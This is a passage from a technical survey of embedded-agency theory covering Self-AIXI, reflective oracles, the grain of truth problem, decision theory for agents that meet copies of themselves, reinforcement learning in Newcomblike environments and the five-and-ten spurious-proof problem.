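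The left side is the gap after whichever action makes it largest, and the right side is the gap after the actions the agent actually takes. With a discount of $\gamma = 0.99$, the left side may exceed the right by at most about 1 per cent. If the agent could gain at most $\beta$ from a single change, the proof bounds its total shortfall by $\beta/(1 - \gamma(1+\alpha))$, which at this discount is $100\beta$ if $\alpha$ is zero and $10{,}000\beta$ if $\alpha$ is 0.01.

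Wyeth objects that the theorem requires a policy class containing $\pi_S$, but the paper gives no example of one. He also finds the off-policy condition, which he calls "reasonable off-policy", hard to interpret and thinks it essentially assumes the conclusion. Catt and colleagues acknowledge the missing example, and they conjecture that the off-policy condition holds for Self-AIXI except in some exotic cases.

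### Sink or swim

Wyeth gives an ordinary-looking example of how the condition can fail, which he credits to a researcher who writes under the name Diffractor. An agent that is an excellent swimmer wants to get from one island to another. Once in the water, it could swim across or choose to sink and drown. The best plan is to jump in and swim.

Suppose that arriving is worth 10 points, drowning costs 90, and staying is worth 0. If the agent gives itself a probability $p$ of swimming once it is in the water, jumping is worth

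$$10p - 90(1-p) = 100p - 90$$

so it jumps only if $p$ is more than 90 per cent. Let its self-model contain two policies that both jump about one day in a million. The first then swims and has a weight of 0.8, while the second sinks and has a weight of 0.2. Jumping is worth −10 points on this forecast, so the agent stays where it is.

If it were in the water, it would compare 10 points for swimming with −90 for sinking, and swim. But its record contains only days on the island, which both policies predicted equally well, so after a thousand days the odds are still 4 to 1. Like an actualist, the agent stays on the island because it might not swim if it jumped, and because it never jumps, it never learns that it would have swum.

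The off-policy condition rules this case out. In the water, the best possible value is 10, but the agent expects −10 from the actions it predicts it will take, a gap of 20. After another day on the island, the gap is about 10. The condition allows the larger gap to exceed the smaller by at most 1 per cent, but here it is twice as large. To meet the condition, the agent would have to know, without ever having jumped, that it would swim. This is why Wyeth finds the condition so close to the conclusion.

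AIXI would jump, because it assumes that it will choose the best action once in the water. Self-AIXI could have the same confidence if it planned ahead as AIXI does, but it could then no longer foresee that its later actions might go wrong. Wyeth suspects that this trade-off is inherent.

The result also depends on a detail of the definition. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that one formula in the Self-AIXI paper uses the policies' weights from before the action under consideration. Judging by the rest of the paper, the intended weights seem to be those from after the action. Suppose the policy that swims is five times as likely to jump as the policy that sinks. An agent that updates on the jump raises the odds of swimming from 4:1 to 20:1, values jumping at about 5 points, and jumps.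 An agent that follows the printed formula keeps the odds at 4:1 and stays.

Updating leads to the right action here, but for a doubtful reason. The agent will swim because swimming is worth more once it is in the water, regardless of what its jump seems to show about its character.

### Why an ordinary predictor leaves out its user

The first criticism concerns the policy class. Catt and colleagues suggest enlarging the class until it contains what the theorem needs. This works for a mixture, because adding an average to the group it came from leaves the average unchanged. It doesn't work so simply for the agent, because adding $\pi_S$ to the class changes $\zeta$, which can change the values of actions and therefore the agent's choices. If those choices change, the policy just added is no longer the agent's.

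Starting with a very large class, such as all computable policies, doesn't solve the problem either. For any computable predictor of digit sequences, another program can run the predictor and always output the digit to which it assigns the lowest probability. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it. So a predictor that succeeds on all computable sequences can't be computable, and an agent that depends on it will usually be uncomputable too.

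Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, show where this happens in Solomonoff induction. Its hypotheses are programs, and some of them run forever without producing the next digit. To avoid waiting forever on these, the predictor needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reveals whether a program will ever finish. The programs have no such oracle, so the predictor is not one of its own hypotheses. If they had one, the predictor would need a stronger oracle to tell which of them finish, and it would again be outside its own class.

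*World-models containing self-models*, a forum post, argues that this is mainly a problem for uncomputable agents like AIXI, and that computable agents can learn models of themselves along with the rest of the world. The cheese maze result supports this for rough self-models. But if a predictor is too small to contain the agent, its learning problem isn't realizable, so the theorem about Self-AIXI doesn't apply.

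### An oracle that answers questions about itself

A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs that can toss coins, including programs that consult the same oracle. A predictor that uses the oracle can therefore belong to the same class of programs as the things it predicts.

A question to the oracle asks whether a program $T$, given an input $x$, outputs 1 with a probability greater than a number $p$. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) sets two rules for the answer. The oracle must answer yes if the probability of outputting 1 is greater than $p$, and no if the probability of outputting 0 is greater than $1-p$. When neither rule applies, it may answer either way or at random.

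The obvious way to break such a device is with a program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. The program asks whether it will itself output 1 with a probability greater than one half. If the answer is yes it outputs 0, and if the answer is no it outputs 1. (A program can contain a description of itself, so it is able to ask this.)

If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, so the answer should have been no. If the oracle always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so the answer should have been yes. If the oracle instead answers yes with probability $r$, the program outputs 1 with probability $1-r$. When $r$ is 0.7, the program outputs 1 with probability 0.3. That is less than one half, so the oracle has to answer no every time, which contradicts $r = 0.7$. When $r$ is 0.3, the program outputs 1 with probability 0.7, so the oracle has to answer yes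 every time, which is also a contradiction. Only $r = 1/2$ is consistent, because the program then outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, neither rule applies, and the oracle can answer yes with probability $1/2$.

The stable value depends on the question. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program will output 1 with a probability greater than 0.8, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The oracle must answer yes 20 per cent of the time, so the program outputs 1 exactly 80 per cent of the time.

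A stable value like this is a fixed point, a set of answers that remains correct after the programs have reacted to it. In a real reflective oracle, all the answers have to be consistent with one another, since any program may ask about any other. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) proves that at least one consistent set of answers exists. The road builders who always depart from the map can't do so here, because the map gives only probabilities, and those are correct.

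The oracle also handles programs that never finish. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer yes for every $p$ below 0.5 and no for every $p$ above 0.7. In the stricter definition that Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues use, the answers switch from yes to no at a single value in between, say 0.6. A predictor can find this value by repeatedly halving the range, without running the program. It then treats the program as one that outputs 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4.

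A reflective oracle is not, in general, a halting oracle. Suppose a program runs another program and outputs 1 if that one finishes. If the other program never finishes, neither output has any probability, so the oracle may answer as though the output were certain to be 1, just as it does when the program finishes. Leike and colleagues prove that no method of querying can decide halting with every reflective oracle.

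They also prove that some reflective oracle is limit computable, which means that an ordinary program can produce guesses that converge to the oracle's answers, although nobody can tell when a guess has become accurate. At stage $k$ the program considers answers to the first $k$ questions, in increments of $2^{-k}$. It runs the programs those questions ask about for at most $k$ steps and throws out any set of answers that already breaks a rule. If a set survives, the program extends it to the next question with finer increments. If no extension survives, it goes back and tries another set. Every set has only finitely many extensions, so the program revises its answers at each stage only finitely often, and they eventually settle.

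With such an oracle, Fallenstein and colleagues built reflective AIXI. Its hypotheses are programs that may consult the oracle, and the agent is itself such a program. To choose between two actions with values $V_1$ and $V_2$ between 0 and 1, it refers the oracle to a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{V_1 - V_2 + 1}{2}$$

and asks whether this is greater than one half. If the values are 0.7 and 0.4, the probability is 0.65, and the agent takes the first action. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm. Without the oracle, an agent that calculated the two values ever more precisely could never confirm an exact tie and might calculate forever.

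The learning problem is now realizable. Wyeth and Hutter point out that, because reflective AIXI is limit computable, there is also a way to approximate it that improves the longer it runs. Nobody has proved as good a result for AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter consider it a serious limitation that the idealised agent still has unlimited computing power.

### The grain of truth problem

Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to solve the grain of truth problem from game theory. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players of a repeated game who each choose the best response to their beliefs about the others. If each player assigns positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use, play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. This positive probability is the grain of truth. The problem is to find a large class of strategies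 that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

It is easy to find small classes of strategies that contain a best response to any beliefs about their members. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, one such class consists of the strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. Adding tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, breaks this property because the best response may then be outside the class. Self-AIXI faces a version of this problem with its policy class, in which the agent is predicting itself.

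The solution is the class of all strategies that a program with access to one shared reflective oracle can follow. It contains every computable strategy. Wyeth and colleagues show that it also contains a mixture that gives each strategy in the class at least a fixed share of its probability, along with the best responses to beliefs based on that mixture. They say the 2016 paper didn't fully state or prove the solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply the missing proof. In an infinitely repeated game that every player knows, players with these beliefs eventually play approximately a Nash equilibrium.

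Earlier impossibility results had made such a class seem unlikely. One of them, by Dean Foster and Peyton Young, applies to matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. A rational player randomises only if both sides have exactly the same value, and a small random change in the payoffs makes an exact tie practically impossible. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable and doesn't allow such arbitrary changes. The way the oracle fills in the probabilities of programs that never finish can also shift the players' beliefs enough to make the two values exactly equal.

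If the players don't know the game, a grain of truth isn't enough. Leike and colleagues describe two players of matching pennies with stubborn beliefs. The first is almost sure that it will get nothing ever again if it departs from the pattern heads, heads, tails. The second believes the same about always playing heads. The first wins two rounds in three and the second wins one in three. Either could win every round by changing its play, but like the agent that won't jump, neither tries because it expects to get nothing afterwards.

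More exploration solves this. In Thompson sampling, an agent samples an environment from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then samples again. Wyeth and colleagues prove that in any computable game, if all players use Thompson sampling, the probability that a player is within any given distance of its best response tends to one. But exploration can be dangerous. Catt and colleagues cite a proof that agents satisfying some stronger guarantees of this kind are certain to die eventually.

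All these results require the players to share one reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for separate agents, though Meulemans and colleagues drew on the earlier oracle work for their theory of agents that model each other. The assumption is more natural for a single agent that uses the oracle to predict both itself and its environment.

For Self-AIXI, the shared oracle resolves Wyeth's first criticism. Nobody has to add the agent to its own policy class, because the class includes all programs that use the oracle, and Self-AIXI is one of them. Wyeth and colleagues prove this but leave the second criticism open, noting that nobody has shown that the off-policy condition holds for any combination of policies and environments.

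### One model or two

Wyeth's own proposal, self-reflective AIXI, has a joint model. It uses one mixture $\xi$ over whole histories of actions and percepts, and the hypotheses are programs that may consult a reflective oracle. It chooses

$$\pi_S(h) \in \arg\max_a\; \mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[\sum_{i \ge t} \gamma_i r_i \;\Big|\; ha\Big]$$

where $t$ is the current turn and $\gamma_i$ is the discount on turn $i$. The agent conditions on the action it is considering and lets the model predict everything after that, including its own later actions. Joint AIXI was probably outside its own hypothesis class, but this agent is inside, so it learns to predict the histories that it produces.

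Wyeth shows that, with a reflective oracle, a joint model agrees with Self-AIXI's two separate mixtures up to a constant factor. Since $\xi$ is now the joint mixture, $\psi$ denotes the mixture over environments, and $\psi^\zeta$ denotes the distribution over histories that $\psi$ and $\zeta$ produce together.

The joint mixture $\xi$ includes the hypothesis that percepts follow $\psi$ and actions follow $\zeta$. If this hypothesis has a starting weight of one in a thousand, $\xi$ never gives a history less than a thousandth of the probability that $\psi^\zeta$ gives it. Conversely, the oracle lets us split $\xi$ into its percept predictions, which are among the environments in $\psi$, and its action predictions, which are among the policies in $\zeta$. If each has a weight of one in a thousand, $\psi^\zeta$ never gives a history less than a millionth of the probability that $\xi$ gives it.

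These factors stay constant as the history grows. A factor of a million is about 20 bits, which is very little over a million turns. Wyeth concludes that Self-AIXI can approximately learn that it is part of its world, and that self-reflective AIXI can learn that it isn't. Without the oracle, the argument fails at the step that splits the joint mixture, because the separated predictions may not be among the hypotheses.

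The agreement barely constrains what the models predict for actions that the agent never takes. If both models assign jumping a probability of one in a billion, they can make completely different predictions about what happens after a jump and still stay within the constant factor.

### Altered actions

Self-reflective AIXI can foresee that its later actions will go wrong, which AIXI could not do in the radioactive room. Suppose a robot earns 5 points for carrying a vase across a room and loses 50 for dropping it. After it has picked up the vase, it always chooses to hold on, but a faulty gripper makes it let go one time in five.

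The robot's history records the actions it carries out. AIXI would keep valuing the attempt at 5 points however often the vase fell. Self-reflective AIXI predicts its own actions as it predicts everything else, and after some experience it expects to let go one time in five, without being told that the gripper is faulty or being given a separate model of faults. It therefore values picking up the vase at $0.8 \times 5 - 0.2 \times 50 = -6$ points and leaves the vase alone.

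The agent doesn't apply this foresight to the action it is choosing now, which it assumes it will carry out. This assumption usually does no harm when faults are random. Wyeth considers faults that occasionally replace the chosen action with another at random, where the agent still picks the best action, and situations where the choice has no effect, so it doesn't matter what the agent picks.

A fault that always swaps two actions is worse for self-reflective AIXI. If choosing to hold on made the robot let go and vice versa, the hardened version of AIXI would learn to choose letting go and would earn 5 points. Self-reflective AIXI would choose to hold on and drop the vase every time. It would at least learn that it always drops vases and would stop picking them up. Wyeth finds the choice to hold on fairly reasonable, since a decision theory should tell us which action the agent wants if it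 is in control. A designer who wanted the vase carried would prefer the hardened agent.

To prove that the agent learns the value of every action, Wyeth also assumes that faults give each action some fixed chance of occurring. He admits that this amounts to free exploration. Such faults would also help the agent on the island, because if one occasionally pushed it into the water, it would find itself swimming and learn to trust itself.

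### A theorem about self-trust

Wyeth wanted to replace the off-policy condition with a clearer assumption, which is that the agent is nearly certain of what kind of agent it is. Let $\psi$ now be the true environment, without any element of chance. The theorem claims that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a $\delta > 0$ such that if

$$\xi \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,\psi^{\pi_S}$$

then $\pi_S$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value. The inequality requires the agent to give a weight of at least $1-\delta$ to the hypothesis that it follows $\pi_S$ in the true environment. An agent that improves each action separately, and expects to go on doing so, would then be close to optimal overall.

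Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken. The proof repeatedly replaces the value of continuing with the value of the best next action, but the agent may underestimate actions it doesn't take.

The two islands show how this can happen. Suppose the agent is 99.9 per cent sure that it follows $\pi_S$, which stays on the island but would swim if it were in the water. It assigns the remaining 0.1 per cent to the hypothesis that it picks every action by tossing a coin. When the agent considers jumping, it conditions on an action that $\pi_S$ never takes, which rules out the first hypothesis. Under the coin-toss hypothesis it swims half the time, so the expected value of jumping is $0.5 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 90 = -40$ points, and the agent stays, just as $\pi_S$ does. Raising its confidence that it follows $\pi_S$ to 99.9999 per cent would change nothing, because conditioning on jumping would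 still rule that hypothesis out.

But the opposite outcome is equally consistent. If $\pi_S$ jumps and swims, then a jump is twice as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second, which raises the odds on the first from 999:1 to about 2,000:1. The agent is then almost certain that it will swim, and jumping is worth nearly 10 points, so it jumps. The agent's trust in itself is the same in both cases, and which one occurs depends on the oracle's fixed point.

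An oracle that favoured the better outcome would solve the agent's problem. Wyeth thinks "cooperative" oracles might allow a repair, but he doubts that the theorem is true as stated. His post still carried the warning in May 2026, and no repair seems to have been published.

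## Embedded universal predictive intelligence: self-prediction among similar agents

An agent that has learned to predict itself can also predict others like it. If two robots run the same program, one robot's choice is evidence about what the other will choose. In November 2025, Meulemans and colleagues built a theory on this idea and called it embedded universal predictive intelligence. Their agent has a joint model, as joint AIXI and self-reflective AIXI do, but they are mainly interested in what happens when several such agents meet.

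### Beliefs about whole universes

Each of the agent's hypotheses is a "universe" $\lambda$, a probability distribution over complete histories. A universe generates the agent's actions as well as its percepts, and it may contain other agents that are learning too. The agent's forecast $\rho$ is the average of the universes, weighted by $w$. It splits into a self-model, $\rho(a \mid h)$, and an environment model, $\rho(e \mid ha)$. When the agent considers an action, it first reweights the universes by how well they predicted that action, as joint AIXI does with its hypotheses.

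If an agent gives weight to universes that contain a copy of it, then when it considers cooperating, it shifts weight towards universes in which both it and the copy cooperate. In the simplest case, where universes are deterministic, the agent considers each action by ruling out every universe in which it acts differently, then picks the action whose remaining universes are best. Meulemans and colleagues describe the agent as acting as if its actions decided which universe it lives in.

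The strength of this effect depends on the prior. Meulemans and colleagues measure it by

$$S(\lambda) = \log_2 \frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

where $\pi$ and $\nu$ are the policy and the environment that make up $\lambda$, and $w(\pi)$ and $w(\nu)$ are their total weights across all universes. Suppose a policy and an environment each have a total weight of one in a thousand. If the agent treats them as unrelated, the universe that combines them has a weight of one in a million. If the agent thinks they nearly always occur together, that universe has a weight of almost one in a thousand, and $S$ is about 10 bits. The upper limit on the agent's total prediction error in that universe then falls from about 20 bits to about 10, although the actual saving may be smaller. If $S$ is zero everywhere, the agent behaves like one with separate beliefs about itself and its environment, as Self-AIXI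 has.

Meulemans and colleagues justify linked beliefs by simplicity. A universe with two identical agents needs only one description of the agent, so its description is about half as long as one for a universe with two different agents of similar complexity. They prove that a Solomonoff prior always links policies to environments, whatever programming language defines it, and that $S$ is arbitrarily large for some pairs. But the theorem doesn't show that the link is strong enough to matter in any particular game. They acknowledge that $S$ measures any correlation in the agent's beliefs, including correlations with environments that don't resemble the agent.

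### A prisoner's dilemma with a possible copy

Take the earlier payoffs, in which each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. Let $q$ now be the probability that the other player is a copy that makes the same choice. Otherwise, the other player cooperates half the time. If the agent's choice doesn't affect its estimate of $q$, its conditional expected payoffs are

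$$\text{cooperate: } 3q + 1.5(1-q) = 1.5 + 1.5q, \qquad \text{defect: } q + 3(1-q) = 3 - 2q$$

Cooperation has the higher payoff when $q$ exceeds 3/7, or about 43 per cent.

An agent that holds the other player's move fixed defects at every $q$. If it thinks the other player will cooperate with probability $x$, it expects $3x$ points from cooperating and $5x + (1-x) = 1 + 4x$ from defecting, so defecting is better by $1 + x$ points.

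The agent still needs a value for $x$, which depends on its self-model. If the agent cooperates with probability $p$, so does a copy, and $x = qp + (1-q)/2$. Suppose that $q$ is 0.9 and the agent uses a uniform distribution for its own action. Then $x$ is 0.5, and the agent expects 3 points from defecting but averages only 1.2. If it has an accurate self-model and knows that it will defect, $x$ falls to 0.05 and it correctly expects 1.2 points, but it still defects.

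| Probability of a copy | Value of defecting | Value of cooperating if a copy's move matches the agent's | Value of cooperating if the other's move is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 3/7 | 2.14 | 2.14 | 0.86 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 2.85 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 |

In the last column, the agent knows it will defect. Both ways of reasoning then give the same value for defecting and differ only in the value they give for cooperating, which the fixed-move agent never tries.

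### Influence or correlation

Evidential decision theorists say that the fixed-move model understates the agent's influence. Their best argument is that an exact copy of the agent runs the same calculation on the same inputs, so it can't defect while the agent cooperates. When $q$ is 1, the fixed-move agent values cooperating at 0 points because it imagines cooperating while the copy defects. But any agent that cooperates with its copy gets 3 points.

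Causal decision theorists say that the correlated model overstates the agent's influence by treating correlation as influence. Their best argument is dominance, the principle that one should take an action that is better in every case. The other player has its own computer, and nothing the agent does now affects it. If the other player is going to cooperate, defecting earns 5 points instead of 3, and if it is going to defect, defecting earns 1 instead of 0. Defectors score less on average than cooperators because they mostly play against other defectors, but an agent facing a defector can't raise its score by cooperating.

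Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, illustrates this argument. An agent can take an opaque box, or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, agents that take only the opaque box average $990,000 and agents that take both average $11,000. But the opaque box is already full or empty, so taking both boxes adds $1,000 in either case. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes this as a conflict between dominance and maximising expected utility, and argues that neither causal nor evidential decision theory captures the problem's causal structure.

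Causal decision theorists can also point to correlations that an agent clearly shouldn't act on. Joint AIXI, for example, treated its own crossing of an old bridge as evidence that the bridge was sound. The evidential argument is much stronger for copies, because a copy does the same calculation as the agent and so makes the same choice, whatever the agent's reasons are.

Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent has complete "logical control" over its exact copies, but it is less clear how much control it has over a near-copy. Two agents may share most of their code and still differ in the part that makes the decision. This matters in practice because, as Meulemans and colleagues point out, many AI agents run on the same underlying models.

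Meulemans and colleagues use evidential reasoning because it allows forms of cooperation that causal reasoning rules out, and because it suits current sequence models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily support interventions. Neither reason establishes that a forecast based on correlations correctly measures an action's influence. The prize-and-frog example showed how a sequence model can go wrong by conditioning on its own action. Functional decision theory, in which an agent asks what its decision procedure should output wherever that procedure runs, is meant to distinguish copies of the agent from things merely correlated with it. Meulemans and colleagues leave it out because it is hard to formalise for sequences of decisions.

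### Discovering that the other player is a copy

Meulemans and colleagues analyse a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two identical agents that don't know they are copies. Each agent remembers the earlier rounds but cares only about its payoff in the current one. It initially assigns probability $\alpha$ to the other agent being an exact copy, and $1-\alpha$ to the other having a policy drawn independently from some prior. Because the agents are identical and break ties in the same way, they always make the same move.

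Let $m_k$ be the prior probability that an independently drawn policy defects for the first $k$ rounds against a player that also defects. After $k$ rounds of mutual defection, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the other player is a copy:

$$\frac{\alpha}{(1-\alpha)\,m_k}$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1 and an independent player is equally likely to cooperate or defect in each early round. The odds start at 1:9 and double with every round of mutual defection. With the payoffs above, cooperating is worthwhile once the odds exceed 3:4 ($q = 3/7$). The agents therefore defect for three rounds, which raises the odds to 8:9, and both cooperate from the fourth round on.

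Suppose instead that half the independent players, weighted by the prior, always defect. Then $m_k$ never falls below one half, and the odds never rise above 2:9. Both agents defect forever, though each is playing against its own copy, because a long run of mutual defection is only weak evidence of a copy if many unrelated players would have produced it too.

An agent can learn to cooperate here without evidential reasoning. If its hypotheses include a world in which the other player copies its move, it can come to believe that its cooperation causes the other player to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues object that this belief is causally incorrect and that giving it a large prior weight is hard to justify. They are right about the causation, but their objection to the prior is doubtful because a program that repeats the last move is very short.

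### What the theorems guarantee

The general results require the agent's prior to have a grain of truth about the whole universe, including the agent itself. The prior must also have a "grain of uncertainty", meaning it gives every possible history nonzero probability. Otherwise, the agent couldn't condition on an action it was certain not to take.

If the agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth, its forecasts converge to the true probabilities along the history it actually experiences. Meulemans and colleagues use this to prove that agents that meet both conditions eventually play arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium in an infinitely repeated game where every agent sees all moves and knows its own payoffs. In such an equilibrium, each agent responds optimally to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how other agents' moves correlate with its own, and those beliefs correctly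 predict what happens.

If all the agents also have the same mixture, their play comes close to an embedded equilibrium, a stricter concept in which the agents agree on what the others would do if one of them departed from its policy. Mutual cooperation between copies can be an embedded equilibrium, but it is not a Nash equilibrium, which assumes that the others would keep their policies if one agent changed its own.

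These beliefs about departures determine whether cooperation is stable. Suppose two copies cooperate in every round. Each may believe that if it defected, the other would defect too, so its payoff would fall from 3 points to 1. Or it may believe that the other would still cooperate, so its payoff would rise to 5. Both beliefs fit a record with no defections, but cooperation is a best response only under the first belief. Evidential and causal decision theorists could therefore agree on everything that will happen and still disagree about what to do.

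The guarantee is weaker outside repeated games. If agents have to learn their payoffs and see only part of what happens, any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium under some beliefs. Like the stubborn players of matching pennies, an agent may never test its beliefs about what would happen if it acted differently. Meulemans and colleagues still prove convergence to an equilibrium in this setting, with an adjustment for the agents' private information, but this result rules out very little behavior.

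To give their agents a grain of truth, Meulemans and colleagues use either a reflective oracle or their new reflective universal inductor, a predictor whose hypotheses are programs that can query the predictor itself. Unlike a reflective oracle, the inductor doesn't reassign the probability that a program never finishes. But it requires all the agents to share one prior and limits how many queries they can make per action, so they can only approximate planning over an unlimited future.

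"Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence" also disproves Catt and colleagues' conjecture about the off-policy condition for Self-AIXI by showing that the condition can fail even with a Solomonoff prior. For a suitably chosen programming language, there is a computable environment in which an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead never converges to the best response to its own beliefs. An agent that plans further and further ahead, with ever smaller errors, avoids this failure.

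The paper reports no experiments, so it provides no evidence about how strongly trained agents link their own choices to those of similar agents.

### Environments that respond to the policy

Learning by trial and error doesn't require a theory of influence. A value-based learner estimates the value of each action from the rewards that follow it and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies how such learners behave when the environment responds to the policy itself as well as to the agent's actions.

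Bell and colleagues call a policy ratifiable if it takes only actions that are optimal given that the agent follows that policy. They prove that a value-based learner can't converge to a policy that isn't ratifiable. If it did, it would keep taking an action that was worse than an alternative. As long as it occasionally tried the alternative, its value estimates would eventually show that the alternative was better, and it would switch.

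Their result implies that the learner can't settle on cooperation in a twin prisoner's dilemma where the twin has the same policy but makes its random choices independently. If the policy cooperates with probability $p$, the learner averages $3p$ points when it cooperates and $1 + 4p$ when it defects. Defecting is better at every $p$, so always defecting is the only ratifiable policy. The twins then get 1 point each, though they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

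If the twin instead copied the learner's random choices too, cooperating would always earn 3 points and defecting 1, so the learner would learn to cooperate. The outcome depends on whether the twin's move follows the learner's policy or its individual actions, and the same is true of the prediction in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor knows only the policy, taking both boxes always earns $1,000 more on average, so the learner can't settle on taking one. But *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016) found that ordinary learning algorithms reached the solution with the highest expected utility in its versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. In Newcomb's problem, we would expect this if the prediction matched each action the learner took.

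Some learners never settle on a policy. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two doors and earns 1 point if its door is open. An opponent who knows the agent's policy blocks one door each turn, chosen independently with the same probabilities the agent uses. The only ratifiable policy is to toss a fair coin, which makes each door worth half a point on average.

A value-based learner that chooses the door with the higher estimate 95 per cent of the time, and the other door 5 per cent of the time, does badly here. The door it favours is open only 5 per cent of the time, while the other is open 95 per cent of the time. The estimate for the favoured door therefore falls until the other overtakes it. The learner then switches doors, the opponent's probabilities switch too, and the cycle repeats. The learner earns an average of 0.095 points per turn, less than a fifth of what it would earn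 by tossing a coin.

A learner that adjusted its probabilities more gradually could settle on the coin toss in this example, but Bell and colleagues prove that gradual adjustment doesn't always work. A ratifiable policy always exists in their setting, yet in some environments a learner normally can't converge to it, and so can't converge at all.

An environment can also respond to what the agent would do in situations that never arise. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes one that simulates the agent after every action, using the same history but with all past rewards set to zero. The agent gains 1 point if the simulated agent chooses the same action and loses 1 point otherwise, so it earns rewards by ignoring rewards. Suppose that the agent guesses this rule and follows it while its rewards fit the guess. The zero rewards in the simulated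 history don't fit, so the simulated agent may abandon the rule and choose a different action. The real agent then loses a point for a choice made only in the simulation. Even a perfect forecast of the agent's actual actions would not be enough to predict this loss, because the reward depends on its policy after a history that never happened.

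## The five-and-ten problem: reasoning to a conclusion about one's own choice

An agent that has its own source code can predict its next action by reasoning about the code, even if it has no past behaviour to learn from. This can go wrong even in an easy decision. A 5-dollar note and a 10-dollar note lie on a table, and the agent may take one. It wants as much money as possible and knows exactly how the world works.

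Demski and Garrabrant write the world and the agent as short programs. The world, $U$, runs the agent, $A$, and pays 5 if $A$ returns 5 and 10 if $A$ returns 10. The agent searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if $A$ returns 5 then $U$ pays $x$, and if $A$ returns 10 then $U$ pays $y$", where $x$ and $y$ can be 0, 5 or 10. It returns 5 if it finds a proof with $x$ greater than $y$, and 10 if its time runs out first. Both programs can refer to their own text through quining, a standard programming trick.

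If the proof search is long enough, the agent takes the 5, even though the design looks safe because the agent gives up the 10 only if it finds a proof that the 5 is better.

### A proof that makes itself true

Let $P$ be the sentence "if $A$ returns 5 then $U$ pays 5, and if $A$ returns 10 then $U$ pays 0". In formal logic, an "if–then" sentence is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so any "if–then" sentence with a false first part is true.

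1. Suppose that $P$ has a proof and that the agent's search is long enough to find it.
2. $P$ gives the 5 a higher payoff than the 10, so the agent returns 5.
3. $U$ then pays 5, which makes the first half of $P$ true.
4. The agent doesn't return 10, so the second half of $P$ begins with something false and is also true.
5. $P$ is therefore true.

So far, this shows only that $P$ would be true if it had a proof. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 closes the gap. It applies to proof systems such as Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. If the system can prove "if $P$ has a proof, then $P$ is true", it can prove $P$ itself. With $\Box$ for "there is a proof that", the theorem is

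$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$$

A system can prove that a sentence is true if it is provable only for sentences that the system can already prove. This is surprising, because we might expect the system to accept this about every sentence.

The argument for the theorem uses a sentence $L$ that amounts to "if $L$ has a proof, then $P$". Suppose $L$ has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that $L$ has a proof. Combining this with $L$ gives a proof of $P$. We are assuming that a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true, so if $L$ has a proof, then $P$. This is $L$ itself, so the system has now proved $L$. It can check this proof too, and $P$ follows.

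The agent's proof system can carry out the five steps above, since they only require reading two short programs. It can therefore prove that a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true, so by Löb's theorem it can prove $P$. The agent finds the proof and takes 5 dollars.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Every step is valid and $P$ is true, but the second half of $P$ is true only because the agent does not take the 10. Thinking for longer would not help, because the agent would find no mistake.

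People can have equally strange beliefs about what they won't do. Someone who knows she will take the 10 might think she would take the 5 only if she were blind. This belief is harmless because it concerns the worse option.

### Which proof comes first

The failure is partly due to the agent's default of taking the 10, because finding a proof can then only make it take the 5. An agent that looked for proofs about both notes, shortest first, would take the 10 here because the real payoffs have very short proofs.

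But spurious proofs can be short too. Vladimir Slepnev gave the first worked example in 2012, in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. In UDT, or updateless decision theory, an agent considers what follows if its program produces a given output. Slepnev's agent receives a proof from another program, checks it, and acts on it if it is valid. By Löb's theorem, the other program can supply a valid proof that the worse action is best, so checking proofs for mistakes doesn't protect the agent.

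This can also happen by accident. Suppose $U$ must finish a long calculation before paying the 10. The natural proof has to follow the calculation to its end, but the spurious proof can skip it by showing that the agent never makes the choice that leads to it. An agent that tries short proofs first may then find the spurious one. If the long calculation ended in a payment of 0, the same proof would lead the agent to the right choice for a bad reason.

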